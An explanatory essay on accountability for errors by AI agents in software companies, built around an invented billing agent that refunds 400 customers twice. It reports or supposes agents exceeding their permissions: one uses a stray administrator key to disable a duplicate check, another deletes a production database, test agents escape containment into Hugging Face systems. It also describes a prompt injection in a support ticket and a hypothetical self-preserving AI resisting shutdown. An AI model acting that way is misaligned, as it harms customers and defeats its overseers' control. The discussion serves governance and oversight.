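# Accountability for errors made by AI agents inside a software company

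## AI agents in a software company and the ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal by calling other software. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent told to "find out why this invoice is wrong and fix it" can search support tickets, read code, query a database and then change something, in an order nobody wrote down in advance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that experts have not settled on a definition, but most definitions include independent planning and action over several steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes an agent, which decides for itself how to reach the user's goal, from an ordinary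 program, which follows a fixed script.

Software companies use agents mostly to write code, and this use is usually measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that someone normally reviews before they join the main version. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Those figures include hobby projects as well as company work. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering managers, put the share at 48% in August among the heaviest adopters in its data from more than 1,300 companies. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed used coding agents at work every day, though JetBrains sells such tools. Stack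 Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found 37% daily use in April, up from 14% a year before, in a poll that also included students and academic researchers.

Claims about the share of code that AI writes vary more. Google reports that AI writes 75% of its new code, which its engineers then review (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that this figure covers only Google and that nobody has measured the industry. In early 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their own merged code on average (DX, *AI generated merged code holds steady at 30*). The best independent measurement is *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which found traces of coding agents in about 72%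 of recently created public projects and 26% of older ones. Many of the new projects are AI tools, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to other codebases, such as a payroll company's.

People still review most of this work. The median company in the Jellyfish data merges only 0.7% of its pull requests with AI as the sole reviewer. But LinearB, another analytics vendor, found in 2.7 million pull requests that changes made by agents wait more than five times as long for review as other changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* says one central problem is that such a change may have no clear owner. These figures exclude refunds, database edits and other direct actions on live systems.

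### What an agent consists of

The language model takes in text and puts out text. By itself it cannot move money or edit a file. Around it runs an ordinary program, the harness, which calls the model, handles its requests to other software and decides when to stop, in the definition of Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. (Usage is loose. Some companies call everything except the model the harness.)

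The builders are the team that configures the agent, connects it to systems and writes its instructions. The instructions cover, in plain language, what the agent is for, what it must not do and when it should ask. The agent's tools are the other programs it can call, such as a ticket search or a refund function, and each request to one is a tool call. Most tools require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is calling and what the caller may do. The agent's data consists of the tickets, code and database rows it reads, the results of its earlier tool calls, and any notes it keeps between sessions.

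When an agent "issues a refund", the model writes a short text in an agreed format, with the name of the tool, a customer number and an amount. The harness reads that text, attaches the credential and sends the request. The payment system checks the credential but cannot check whether the reasoning behind the request was sound.

This division of labour matters when something breaks, because "the model got it wrong" describes only one part of the system. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, argues that one can only judge a model and its harness together. Liu cites an early demonstration using GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on a standard set of programming exercises. Changing only the program around the model, so that it worked in repeated rounds, raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 95.1%, above that of the stronger GPT-4 answering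 in one go.

### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a company sells subscription software to small businesses. Its billing agent can read support tickets, the company's code and the billing database, and it can open pull requests and issue refunds. A bug has charged 400 customers full price instead of the discounted price they were due. One evening, a support lead asks the agent to refund them and fix the bug.

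1. The harness puts together the builders' instructions, a list of tools and the support lead's request, and sends all of it to the model as text.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a search for tickets about missing discounts. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
3. Over several more rounds the model reads the discount code, finds the faulty line and queries the billing database for every invoice that the line affected. It gets 400 rows. Up to this point the agent has changed nothing.
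4. The model writes a refund call for the first customer. The harness attaches the refund credential, and the payment service pays. This changes production, the live systems that customers use, and no person has looked at it.
5. The agent does the same for the other 399.
6. The model corrects the faulty line and opens a pull request. An engineer reads it the next morning, tries the change in staging, a separate copy of the system for trials, and merges it. Only then does the fix reach production.

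So one request reached production by two routes, and only the code went past a reviewer.

An agent differs from an ordinary script because each result informs its next choice. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files travel receipts. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not know the cap, may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. The agent chooses this step without being programmed to, and the same freedom lets it make mistakes. Liu and IMDA both warn that a small early mistake can grow over a long chain of steps.

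On the night of the error, the billing agent issues all 400 refunds and then issues them all again. By morning the customers have received twice what the company owed them, and people first call the support lead, whose name is on the request.

### The people around the agent

The support lead is only one of the people whose decisions shaped that night.

| Role | Part in the billing example |
|---|---|
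| User | The support lead, who gives the agent its task and words it |
| Builder | The engineers who write the instructions, connect the tools and test the agent |
| Owner | The named person or team that answers for the running agent and has the power to change or stop it |
| Platform team | Issues the agent's credentials and sets what each of them opens |
| Security team | Sets the minimum guardrails (measures that limit what an agent reads or does) and tries to break them |
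| Manager | Decides that an agent may issue refunds at all, and by when it has to work |
| Vendor | An outside company that supplies the model, the agent product or the infrastructure, such as the payment service |

In a small company, one engineer may be the builder, the platform team and the owner. IMDA divides the work inside an organisation among four groups: leaders, who set the permitted uses and the limits on data; product teams, who build, test and monitor; security teams; and users. None of the four is a single named owner, but IMDA includes a case from the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore in which a "use case owner" remains accountable for the responsible use of a report-drafting agent, while other teams assess its risks, maintain it and check its drafts. IMDA also advises companies to issue agent identities from one central system and to tie each to a supervising agent, a human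 user or a department, so that someone can later trace an action to a name.

Responsibility for errors is harder to assign when an agent works across departments. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, quotes James Cook, a consultant at IBM, on an agent that explains parental leave, calculates who is eligible and then files the request. If it gets a rule wrong, the mistake could belong to HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. The billing agent raises the same problem because it does support work with finance's money, on code that belongs to engineering.

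### Four kinds of error

IMDA separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. This distinction describes the action, but whoever has to explain and repair the damage also needs to know where the mistake originated. Agent errors fall into four kinds by origin, and the double refund could have been any of them.

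An agent can make a wrong choice while acting within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds might send every refund again without checking the first batch, because the payment service is slow and the model mistakes missing confirmations for failures. The agent's builders have the most to explain, since they could have tested it against a slow payment service. The vendor of the model may also have something to explain.

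The error could have been an action that nobody meant to permit. The payment service might reject the second batch as duplicates, and the agent might then use an administrator's key it found in the code to switch off the duplicate check. Aquino recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental platform, deleted the production database with a token from an unrelated file. The support lead could not have answered questions about a stray key, which go to the platform team that issued it and the person who left it in the code.

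In both versions, the payment service received a valid credential. The versions differ in what people in the company had intended, and if nobody wrote that down beforehand, the two kinds are very hard to tell apart afterwards.

The third possibility is that the agent faithfully carries out a bad instruction. Suppose the support lead had pasted in one list from support and one from finance, with the same 400 customers on both, and asked for a refund for every line. The agent would have followed the request by refunding each customer twice. Here the user does have to answer for the error, though perhaps not alone, because a careful colleague would have noticed the repeated names and asked about them. How readily an agent asks depends partly on its vendor. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations to encourage such pauses, and reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as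 often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

Finally, the agent may have acted on false, stale or hostile text. For example, it might read a copy of the billing database that refreshes only at midnight. At eleven, after the first batch of refunds, the copy still shows 400 customers waiting for their money, so the agent refunds them again. Or a customer might write in a ticket that all earlier refunds have failed and that the agent must resend them. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent is only supposed to process. It can work because the ticket and the builders' instructions both reach the model as text. In the first case, the people to ask are those who maintain the copy and those who let an agent make payments based on it. In the second, the security team has to explain why a customer's message could trigger payments.

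Real failures will often combine several faults, such as a stale copy and a missing duplicate check. Some failures have no single step that is obviously bad. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users authorise a task, software permits single operations, and harm builds up in the outcome, as when engineers at Amazon authorised help with coding and got a thirteen-hour outage. Every refund on the bad night was plausible, with the right customer and the right amount. The harm came from the total, which no one had authorised and no part of the system was checking.

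The kind of error makes no difference to the 400 customers, whose bank statements look the same in all four versions, and IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for its actions whatever the error. It matters a great deal inside the company, because the person who can explain a failure and prevent the next one is usually the person who controls the part where it began. The support lead controls only the wording of a request, so if the company questions nobody else, it may get better requests, but the stray key will still be in the code.

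## What it means to be accountable for an agent's action

"Responsible" can mean having caused an error, having had the task, being accountable, being to blame or being legally liable. When the head of finance asks who is responsible for the double refund, one colleague names the agent, another names the support lead and a third names the company. They may all be right, because the word has these different meanings.

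In the version of the night in which the agent mistook a slow payment service for failed refunds, many things caused the second batch. An act or omission usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson applies this test to failures in large organisations in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The agent's repeated calls pass the test, as do the support lead's request, the slow payment service, the builders' failure to try the agent against a slow service, and the manager's decision to let an agent pay out money at all. Thompson points out that passing the test only makes a person one causal factor among several. Singling out one person as *the* cause requires a further judgement about what anyone could have expected of that person.

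A task is whatever someone assigned. The support lead assigned the agent to issue the refunds, the builders were assigned to test the agent, and the support lead still had the task of getting the customers their money. Software can have a task in this sense, as a thermostat has the task of keeping a room warm, so it is harmless for a colleague to say that the agent "was responsible for" the refunds.

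Being accountable for an agent's action means having to explain and justify it to someone with the standing to ask. The billing agent's owner has to answer to the head of finance, even after sleeping through the night and doing nothing wrong.

Blame requires fault. On Thompson's account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, but deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. A builder who skipped the test is therefore to blame if they knew that the payment service often lagged, but not if nobody had told them and they could not have found out. The support lead is easy to blame because they were the person closest to the agent, a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone.

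Legal liability concerns who has to compensate whom. Here the company bears the first loss, because it paid customers twice what it owed them. But if it takes the second payment back without warning and a customer's rent payment bounces, that customer may have a claim, and would normally bring it against the company. For example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice. The company could settle every such claim without finding out why its agent paid twice. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only at who must pay leaves out much that is useful in the idea of responsibility.

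### Accountability as a relationship

Of the five, accountability is the one a company can most easily assign before anything goes wrong. Mark Bovens, who wanted to establish whether European Union officials answer to anybody, gives a workable definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

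| Part | What it requires | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or organisation whose conduct is in question | The agent's owner |
| Forum | A specific person or body that can demand an account | The head of finance |
| Explanation | The actor has to inform the forum, give reasons and take questions | The owner explains why the agent could refund one invoice twice |
| Judgement | The forum approves or disapproves of the conduct | The head of finance finds the missing duplicate check unacceptable |
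| Consequences | Something may follow for the actor, formally or informally | The owner may not run refunds overnight until the check exists |

The owner is accountable for letting an agent pay out money through a service that did not check for duplicates. The owner can justify, or fail to justify, that conduct, but did not send the refunds and has no special insight into why the model repeated them.

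Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from passing on information. The consequences need not be punishments. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to impose one, and because a forum may also reward the actor or veto a decision. So a blameless review, in which reviewers look for causes and punish nobody, can still hold an owner to account if the reviewers can send the agent back for repair.

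Bovens's definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. A dashboard that displays every tool call provides transparency, but there is no forum if nobody in particular has to look at it or answer for what it shows. A cap on nightly refunds is a form of control, which includes any means of steering conduct in advance. Bovens also describes a "problem of many eyes", in which one actor faces several forums with different standards. The head of finance wants to know about the total and the security team wants to know about the credential, so an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

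### Why the agent cannot be the actor

Nothing so far rules out putting the agent itself in the actor's place. The argument against doing so runs as follows.

1. To be accountable, one has to be able to answer for what happened and be affected by the consequences.
2. An AI agent can do neither.
3. So the agent is not accountable for what it does.
4. Someone has to be accountable for it.
5. So a person or an organisation has to be.

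People who make this argument often leave out the fourth step. Without it, they have shown only that the agent is not accountable, which leaves open the possibility that nobody is.

The best-known version is a sheet of paper, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, which says "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The evidence for its origin is thin. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected what people knew about the sheet in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), believes a picture of it first appeared online in February 2017, posted by someone who later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

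In the Metabunk forum thread *IBM*, readers made out more text showing through the sheet. The text lists the computer's authority, its responsibility (to perform as the programmer directed) and its accountability ("none whatsoever"). One reader finds a real training document more believable than an elaborate hoax. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but this is weak confirmation because IBM's archive has no copy. The sheet is probably genuine, but the evidence is only photographs and one person's account.

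The conclusion that a computer must never make decisions is doubtful. A Metabunk poster objects that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable. If that is right, a computer may make decisions as long as an accountable person decided that it could. For example, the billing agent made 800 payments in one night, and nobody would have objected to the first 400.

The second premise, that an agent can neither answer nor suffer consequences, needs more care, because the head of finance can ask the agent why it paid twice and get a fluent reply. But DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that a call to a language model often carries no memory of earlier calls unless developers build that in. Without that memory, the reply is at best a reading of the log, which an engineer could also read, and someone has to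 check it. The agent also has no obligation to explain itself and does so only on request.

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that engineers can retrain a model, take away its tools or shut it down, but that none of this gives it a personal stake in what happens next. A human operator knows before acting that they may face consequences later for misusing their authority, and this knowledge affects the decision. A model has no career to protect, and although it may predict the consequences of an action very well, it does not bear them.

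A commenter on Andy Masley's blog takes the opposite view, that the whole purpose of holding people accountable is to change bad behaviour, and that training already does this to AI systems. Training does work on behaviour before the next decision, much as fear of dismissal does, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on human beings is often weak and not always fair. But a company like the one with the billing agent usually does not train the model. To change what the agent does, someone there has to rewrite the instructions, withdraw the refund tool or complain to the vendor. If that person does nothing, the agent will behave the same way next month, and the head of finance will want to know why. So even if accountability is only a way of changing behaviour, the company still needs a person who has to explain whether the behaviour changed.

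The premise is also about current systems and may not always hold. DeBardeleben allows that a future system might care about staying in operation, and threats could then work on it. He doubts that anyone should want this. A system with strong reasons to preserve itself might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

### The case for giving an AI system some responsibilities

A more serious challenge is the view that an accountable party needs neither a mind nor a career. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful. On this view, the community decides whether an AI system is a person rather than discovering it. The community can also confer only part of the bundle, so an AI system might be open to sanctions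 and able to make contracts without having a vote or being thought conscious.

The main precedent Leibo and colleagues use is maritime law. A ship can do immense damage while its owner is abroad, hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Courts therefore allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. Officers arrest it, and if no owner comes forward to pay the claim, the court can have it sold. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there will be no responsible person to find. A court could instead seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. This requires the agent to be what they call addressable, meaning that it has a stable identity, such as an entry in a public register, that lets others find it and impose consequences on it.

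This shows that the first premise is too strict if "affected by the consequences" must mean suffering, since a ship feels nothing when a court sells it. But the arrangement works largely because the ship is worth money to someone, who either defends it or loses it. Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have no owner, or none that anyone can identify.

The billing agent, by contrast, belongs to a company with a name, an address and a bank account. A fund set aside in the agent's name to cover wrong refunds would still be the company's money, and managers might be tempted to treat the matter as closed once the fund had paid out. The part of the proposal that applies here is the stable identity, which IMDA also recommends, because it lets the company trace a refund to one agent and then to that agent's owner.

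### Accountability before the action

Suppose the company accepts the argument and tells the owner in January that any double payment will count against her. On the night of the error, she is asleep while the model reads a list of missing confirmations, so the threat has no effect on what the model writes next. The threat could only have prevented the error by leading her to ask beforehand for a payment service that rejects a second refund on the same invoice.

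DeBardeleben's core argument is about what he calls accountability asymmetry. When a person acts with delegated authority, the consequences fall on that person, whereas the consequences of an agent's action fall on the people and institutions around it, usually afterwards. His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the job finish by loosening an error tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who did that would know that she might face consequences later. The institution's later embarrassment will not stop the agent, so something in the deployment has to block the shortcut.

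He therefore separates who pays after a failure from what stops the action from going through. Liability deals with who pays. It helps stop the action only if the organisation turns it into limits set before the agent acts, along with records that allow a later review. How much of this an agent needs depends on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo, so an assistant that only summarises logs needs little.

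DeBardeleben considers two objections to his own argument. The first is that firm-level responsibility may already be the whole answer, since the law holds firms responsible for autopilots and medical devices, and nobody looks for accountability inside the devices themselves. He mostly agrees, but replies that a firm's responsibility still has to be connected to the particular action somehow. The second is that he has only renamed ordinary operational safety. He largely accepts this too, and says that the ordinary controls are how the firm's responsibility takes effect after an agent proposes an action and before it is carried out.

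His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much difference such limits make. Accountability still has some value on its own, because people who expect to answer for the result are more likely to insist on the duplicate check in a busy quarter and to object when a colleague proposes removing it because it slows the refunds down. But naming an owner without changing what the agent can do would not have affected that night's refunds.

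### The responsibility gap

The claim that someone has to be accountable still needs a defence, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias gives a reason to doubt it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the result. The user of a candle is therefore responsible if it burns down a house in the ordinary way, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no one who lights a candle expects that.

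Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. He had not given the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer may have proved that the system would eventually reach good average waiting times, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The system learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors in normal operation. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that does not guarantee how any one lift will behave.

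Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them fairly. Society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

Unlike the lift, a billing agent usually relies on a language model that stays fixed while it works, and only the text it reads and the notes it keeps change. Other parts of the argument fit the agent better than they fitted the technology of 2004. Nobody can tell how the agent will handle a slow payment service by inspecting its neural network. Matthias also observes that an autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault only much later, as happened to the owner who was asleep.

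### The problem of many hands

Matthias worries that nobody had enough control. An older difficulty in organisations is that control is divided among too many people. Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he noted that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual remedies, holding the person at the top responsible or holding everybody responsible, arguing that both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

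In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, including the problem of many hands. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restate all four, and each has a counterpart in the aftermath of the double refund.

- Many hands: the support lead, the builders, the platform team, the manager and the vendor each did something without which the error would not have happened.
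- Bugs: a builder shrugs that software always has errors and that models sometimes repeat themselves.
- The computer as scapegoat: the incident report blames the agent, as though it were a colleague who had let everyone down.
- Ownership without liability: the vendor sells the model and denies responsibility for what it does.

Blaming the computer for an agent's actions can draw attention away from the human decisions behind them. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. No human had directed each step, and some people said the model had "gone rogue". DeBardeleben objects that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that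 failed. On the evidence he had, the system was still pursuing the task it had been given.

Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the whole organisation to account, so outsiders don't have to find the right individual. It can hold the person at the top to account, who answers to the outside world and then questions subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for everybody, which Bovens considers fair only in special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate strategy when imposing sanctions.

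A software company can reasonably combine collective and individual accountability. Customers should be able to hold the whole company to account, since they cannot know who built what. Inside the company, collective accountability alone would leave the head of finance with nobody to question. She needs a named person who is responsible for explaining the error, and any blame should depend on each person's part in it.

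Thompson's later work addresses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which comes up often in such inquiries. Another engineer would surely have connected the refund tool if this one had refused. But if that excuse clears one engineer, it clears all the others too, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no one else had been ready to do the same. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Even if no one can say who is responsible for "the refund disaster", it may be quite easy to say who decided to go live without testing against a slow payment service.

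### A real gap or an unassigned duty

If everyone in the billing example took reasonable care, it is an open question whether the double refund falls into a responsibility gap or the company just forgot to assign someone a necessary task.

Those who see a real responsibility gap can point out that nobody chose the second batch of refunds and nobody could have predicted it. The builders had tested the agent as well as builders ordinarily do, the vendor had never seen this payment service, and the support lead had made a sensible request. Blaming one of them would punish someone for something beyond their control, which is the injustice that concerned Matthias. Even Thompson, who wants to pursue individual responsibility further than most, admits that after a large organisational failure, everyone's faults may add up to much less than the harm.

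Those who see an unassigned duty reply that responsibility does not require control over the particular action. Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, even if they could not have foreseen the specific one. Any competent developer knows that a program may resend a request when no confirmation arrives, so the company could have given someone the job of preventing duplicate payments. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is close to the main one for a company that chose to let an agent handle its refunds.

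Matthias's argument also depends on the claims that society cannot do without these machines and that human supervision of them is often impossible or too expensive. He was thinking of planetary exploration and of cancer diagnosis in places with no pathologist. These claims don't apply well to the billing company, which could have left the refunds until the morning, capped the total, or kept the old procedure.

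A person can be accountable for an agent's error without having controlled it. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires somebody to explain their own conduct to somebody else, and a company can arrange that in advance for any agent it runs. Sometimes nobody is to blame for an error because no one could reasonably have anticipated it. The company can accept that finding as long as the agent's owner still has to explain the error and see to the repair.

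Thompson proposes a similar remedy. He would have an organisation name specific people in advance as overseers, with a duty to monitor how it works and to make or recommend changes. If the same failure happens again, everyone will know whom to ask, however many people contributed to it. He notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. He also wants overseers to be knowledgeable and independent, and admits that these requirements are in tension. For example, the engineer who built the billing agent probably knows it best, but may also be the last to suspect that it is at fault.

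## Who owns a deployed agent

Owning a deployed agent means having the duty to answer for it, the power to change or stop it, and the knowledge to use that power well. The same person or team needs all three. Thompson's overseers can only recommend changes, which is too little power for someone in charge of software that pays out money at night.

Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in an IBM survey said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, CIO Dive reports. The survey covered 2,000 technology executives in 33 geographies from January to April 2026, according to Frontier Enterprise's *CIOs, CTOs face growing AI control gap as enterprise deployment scales*. An agent's owner can be in the same position. Suppose the billing company names its billing operations manager, who runs the refund process, as the agent's owner, but only the platform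 team can withdraw the refund credential. If a puzzled customer's message reaches her at midnight, halfway through the second batch, she can only watch the refunds going out while she looks for an engineer's phone number. The next day, the head of finance asks why she didn't stop the agent, and she has to explain that she didn't have the access to do so.

The platform engineer, by contrast, can revoke any credential in the company within a minute, but nobody expects him to monitor refunds. He'll act if someone calls him, but otherwise he has no reason to check whether the night's refund total looks high.

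An owner who has both the duty and the power can still lack the knowledge. Avalara's *Finance Leaders are Racing to Deploy AI Agents Before Governance is Ready* (2026) reports that 76% of the finance leaders surveyed said they had no dedicated in-house expertise in how their agents work. The billing operations manager needs to know what a normal night's refunds come to, which systems the agent can reach, and what happens to work it leaves half done, though she doesn't need to understand neural networks. If she stops the agent after 250 of 400 refunds, someone has to know which 250 customers have been refunded before anyone restarts it. Technical knowledge alone is not enough either. Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, warns in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a specialist who can validate models but doesn't know the work being automated could miss the most consequential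 change.

### "You build it, you run it"

Software companies already have a rule that keeps duty, power and knowledge with the same people. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, stated it in a 2006 interview as "You build it, you run it". At Amazon, the developers of a service ran it themselves. In the older arrangement, developers handed a finished program to a separate operations team, which kept it running and took the calls at night. Vogels argued that running a service brought its developers into daily contact with the software and its customers, and that the feedback improved the service. Another argument is that people who will be woken by a fault try harder to prevent it.

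The rule works less well when one team builds an agent and another gives it tasks. The builders don't fully control what the agent does, because each request from the support lead also shapes its behaviour. They also can't always tell when it has gone wrong. The payment service accepted all 800 refunds, so the engineers' monitoring tools recorded them as successes. Whether a customer should have received the money depends on the refund policy, which engineers don't write. The fix may be a clearer policy or a return to issuing large batches by hand, rather than a change to the code.

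So the builders can keep the agent available, fast and secure without knowing whether it paid the right people. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* addresses this by splitting accountability in two. Where a person leads the work and agents assist, the user owns the output, and whoever builds and tunes the agents is accountable for their accuracy and guardrails. In McKinsey's example, marketing managers approve the emails that an AI system writes, while a marketing operations specialist adjusts the system. Where agents lead the work, McKinsey expects the two lines of accountability to merge, but this leaves open who would then be accountable. The billing agent was leading the work, since the support lead approved the task but none of the individual refunds.

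Vogels's rule still suits a coding agent that a team sets up for its own codebase, because the same engineers write the requests, configure the agent and maintain the code.

### What managers say when asked

Managers disagree widely about who should answer for an agent that serves several departments. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, a study by researchers at the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to founders. Asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error, about a quarter named the employee using it, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

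Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on Bloomberg, describes the employee in the question as the one who *deployed* the AI, not the one who used it. This wording matters because at the billing company these are different people, and a respondent could reasonably blame one and excuse the other. In the same article, Jeremy Korst, a partner at GBK and co-author of the study, says that when he put the question to senior leaders, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

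In June 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,505 senior finance leaders in four countries for Avalara, which sells tax software and AI agents. All worked at companies that had deployed, tried out or evaluated agents in the past year. Asked about a significant agent error, 17% said accountability would be unclear and another 6% said no individual or team would be accountable. Only 16% expected the executive who approved the investment to be held personally accountable. Yet *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could give an auditor a clear and complete explanation of an agent's actions. This confidence is hard to reconcile with the 76% who lack in-house expertise, unless many of them expect the IT department or the vendor to give the explanation.

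Answers differ in other polls, where the question is worded differently. In a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026, 24% of leaders said the chief executive is ultimately responsible for business outcomes driven by AI, while 29% named a mix of senior executives, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026). "Outcomes" includes profits as well as errors, which may explain why respondents named more senior people. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, 37% said that AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

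These surveys record opinions, which may not match what people do after a real error. A manager may name the risk team as responsible at a company where everyone actually calls the support lead. The surveys do show that a company can't rely on its staff to agree on who the owner is without being told.

### The candidates

The user bears the most responsibility when the error starts in the request. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring software company Teramind, described two such cases to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur retold them. At a large American retailer, an employee automated customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a marketing employee's faulty prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers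 ordered it.

Both employees controlled the faulty wording, but they also seem to have set up the automation, which would make them builders too. The support lead only typed a request into an agent that others had configured, and could not have capped the refunds or withdrawn the credential. Making the support lead the owner would hold them responsible for things they could not control. They should be accountable for the wording of a request and the facts they supply with it, such as the two overlapping customer lists.

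Builders have the power that users lack, and they know the agent best. They are the right people to question when it makes a poor choice within its permissions, such as resending refunds because a slow payment service has not confirmed them. But if they owned the agent, they would decide business matters by default, including when a customer is due a refund and how large a nightly total is acceptable. They would also be judging their own work, the conflict that worried Thompson.

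The argument for making the user's manager the owner is that managers already answer for their staff's other work. The manager decides who may use the agent, what training they get and whether they have time to check its results. If three people on the support team paste in unchecked lists in the same month, the problem is probably how the manager runs the team. But the manager has authority only over the people who use the agent. If support, sales and finance all use the billing agent, none of their three managers can sensibly rewrite its instructions for the other two.

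A risk team sees every agent in the company and has no stake in any one of them. It should have to explain why a company-wide rule is missing, such as a ban on administrator keys in code or a requirement to protect against instructions hidden in customer messages. But if it owned the agents, it would be checking itself, and it is unlikely to know what a normal night of refunds looks like. In Bovens's terms, a risk team is more useful as a forum that questions owners than as the actor who has to answer.

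Only the vendor can change the model. If an update makes the model repeat tool calls it used to make once, and the vendor gave no warning, the vendor has to explain the defect. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, accepts this in ITPro, but says that a company that chose to connect an agent to its own systems can't then put all the blame on its supplier. In practice, the billing company can switch off its own agent immediately, but it can only ask the vendor to change the model and may wait days for a reply. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent and can act alone from those that cross into other organisations, where it can't.

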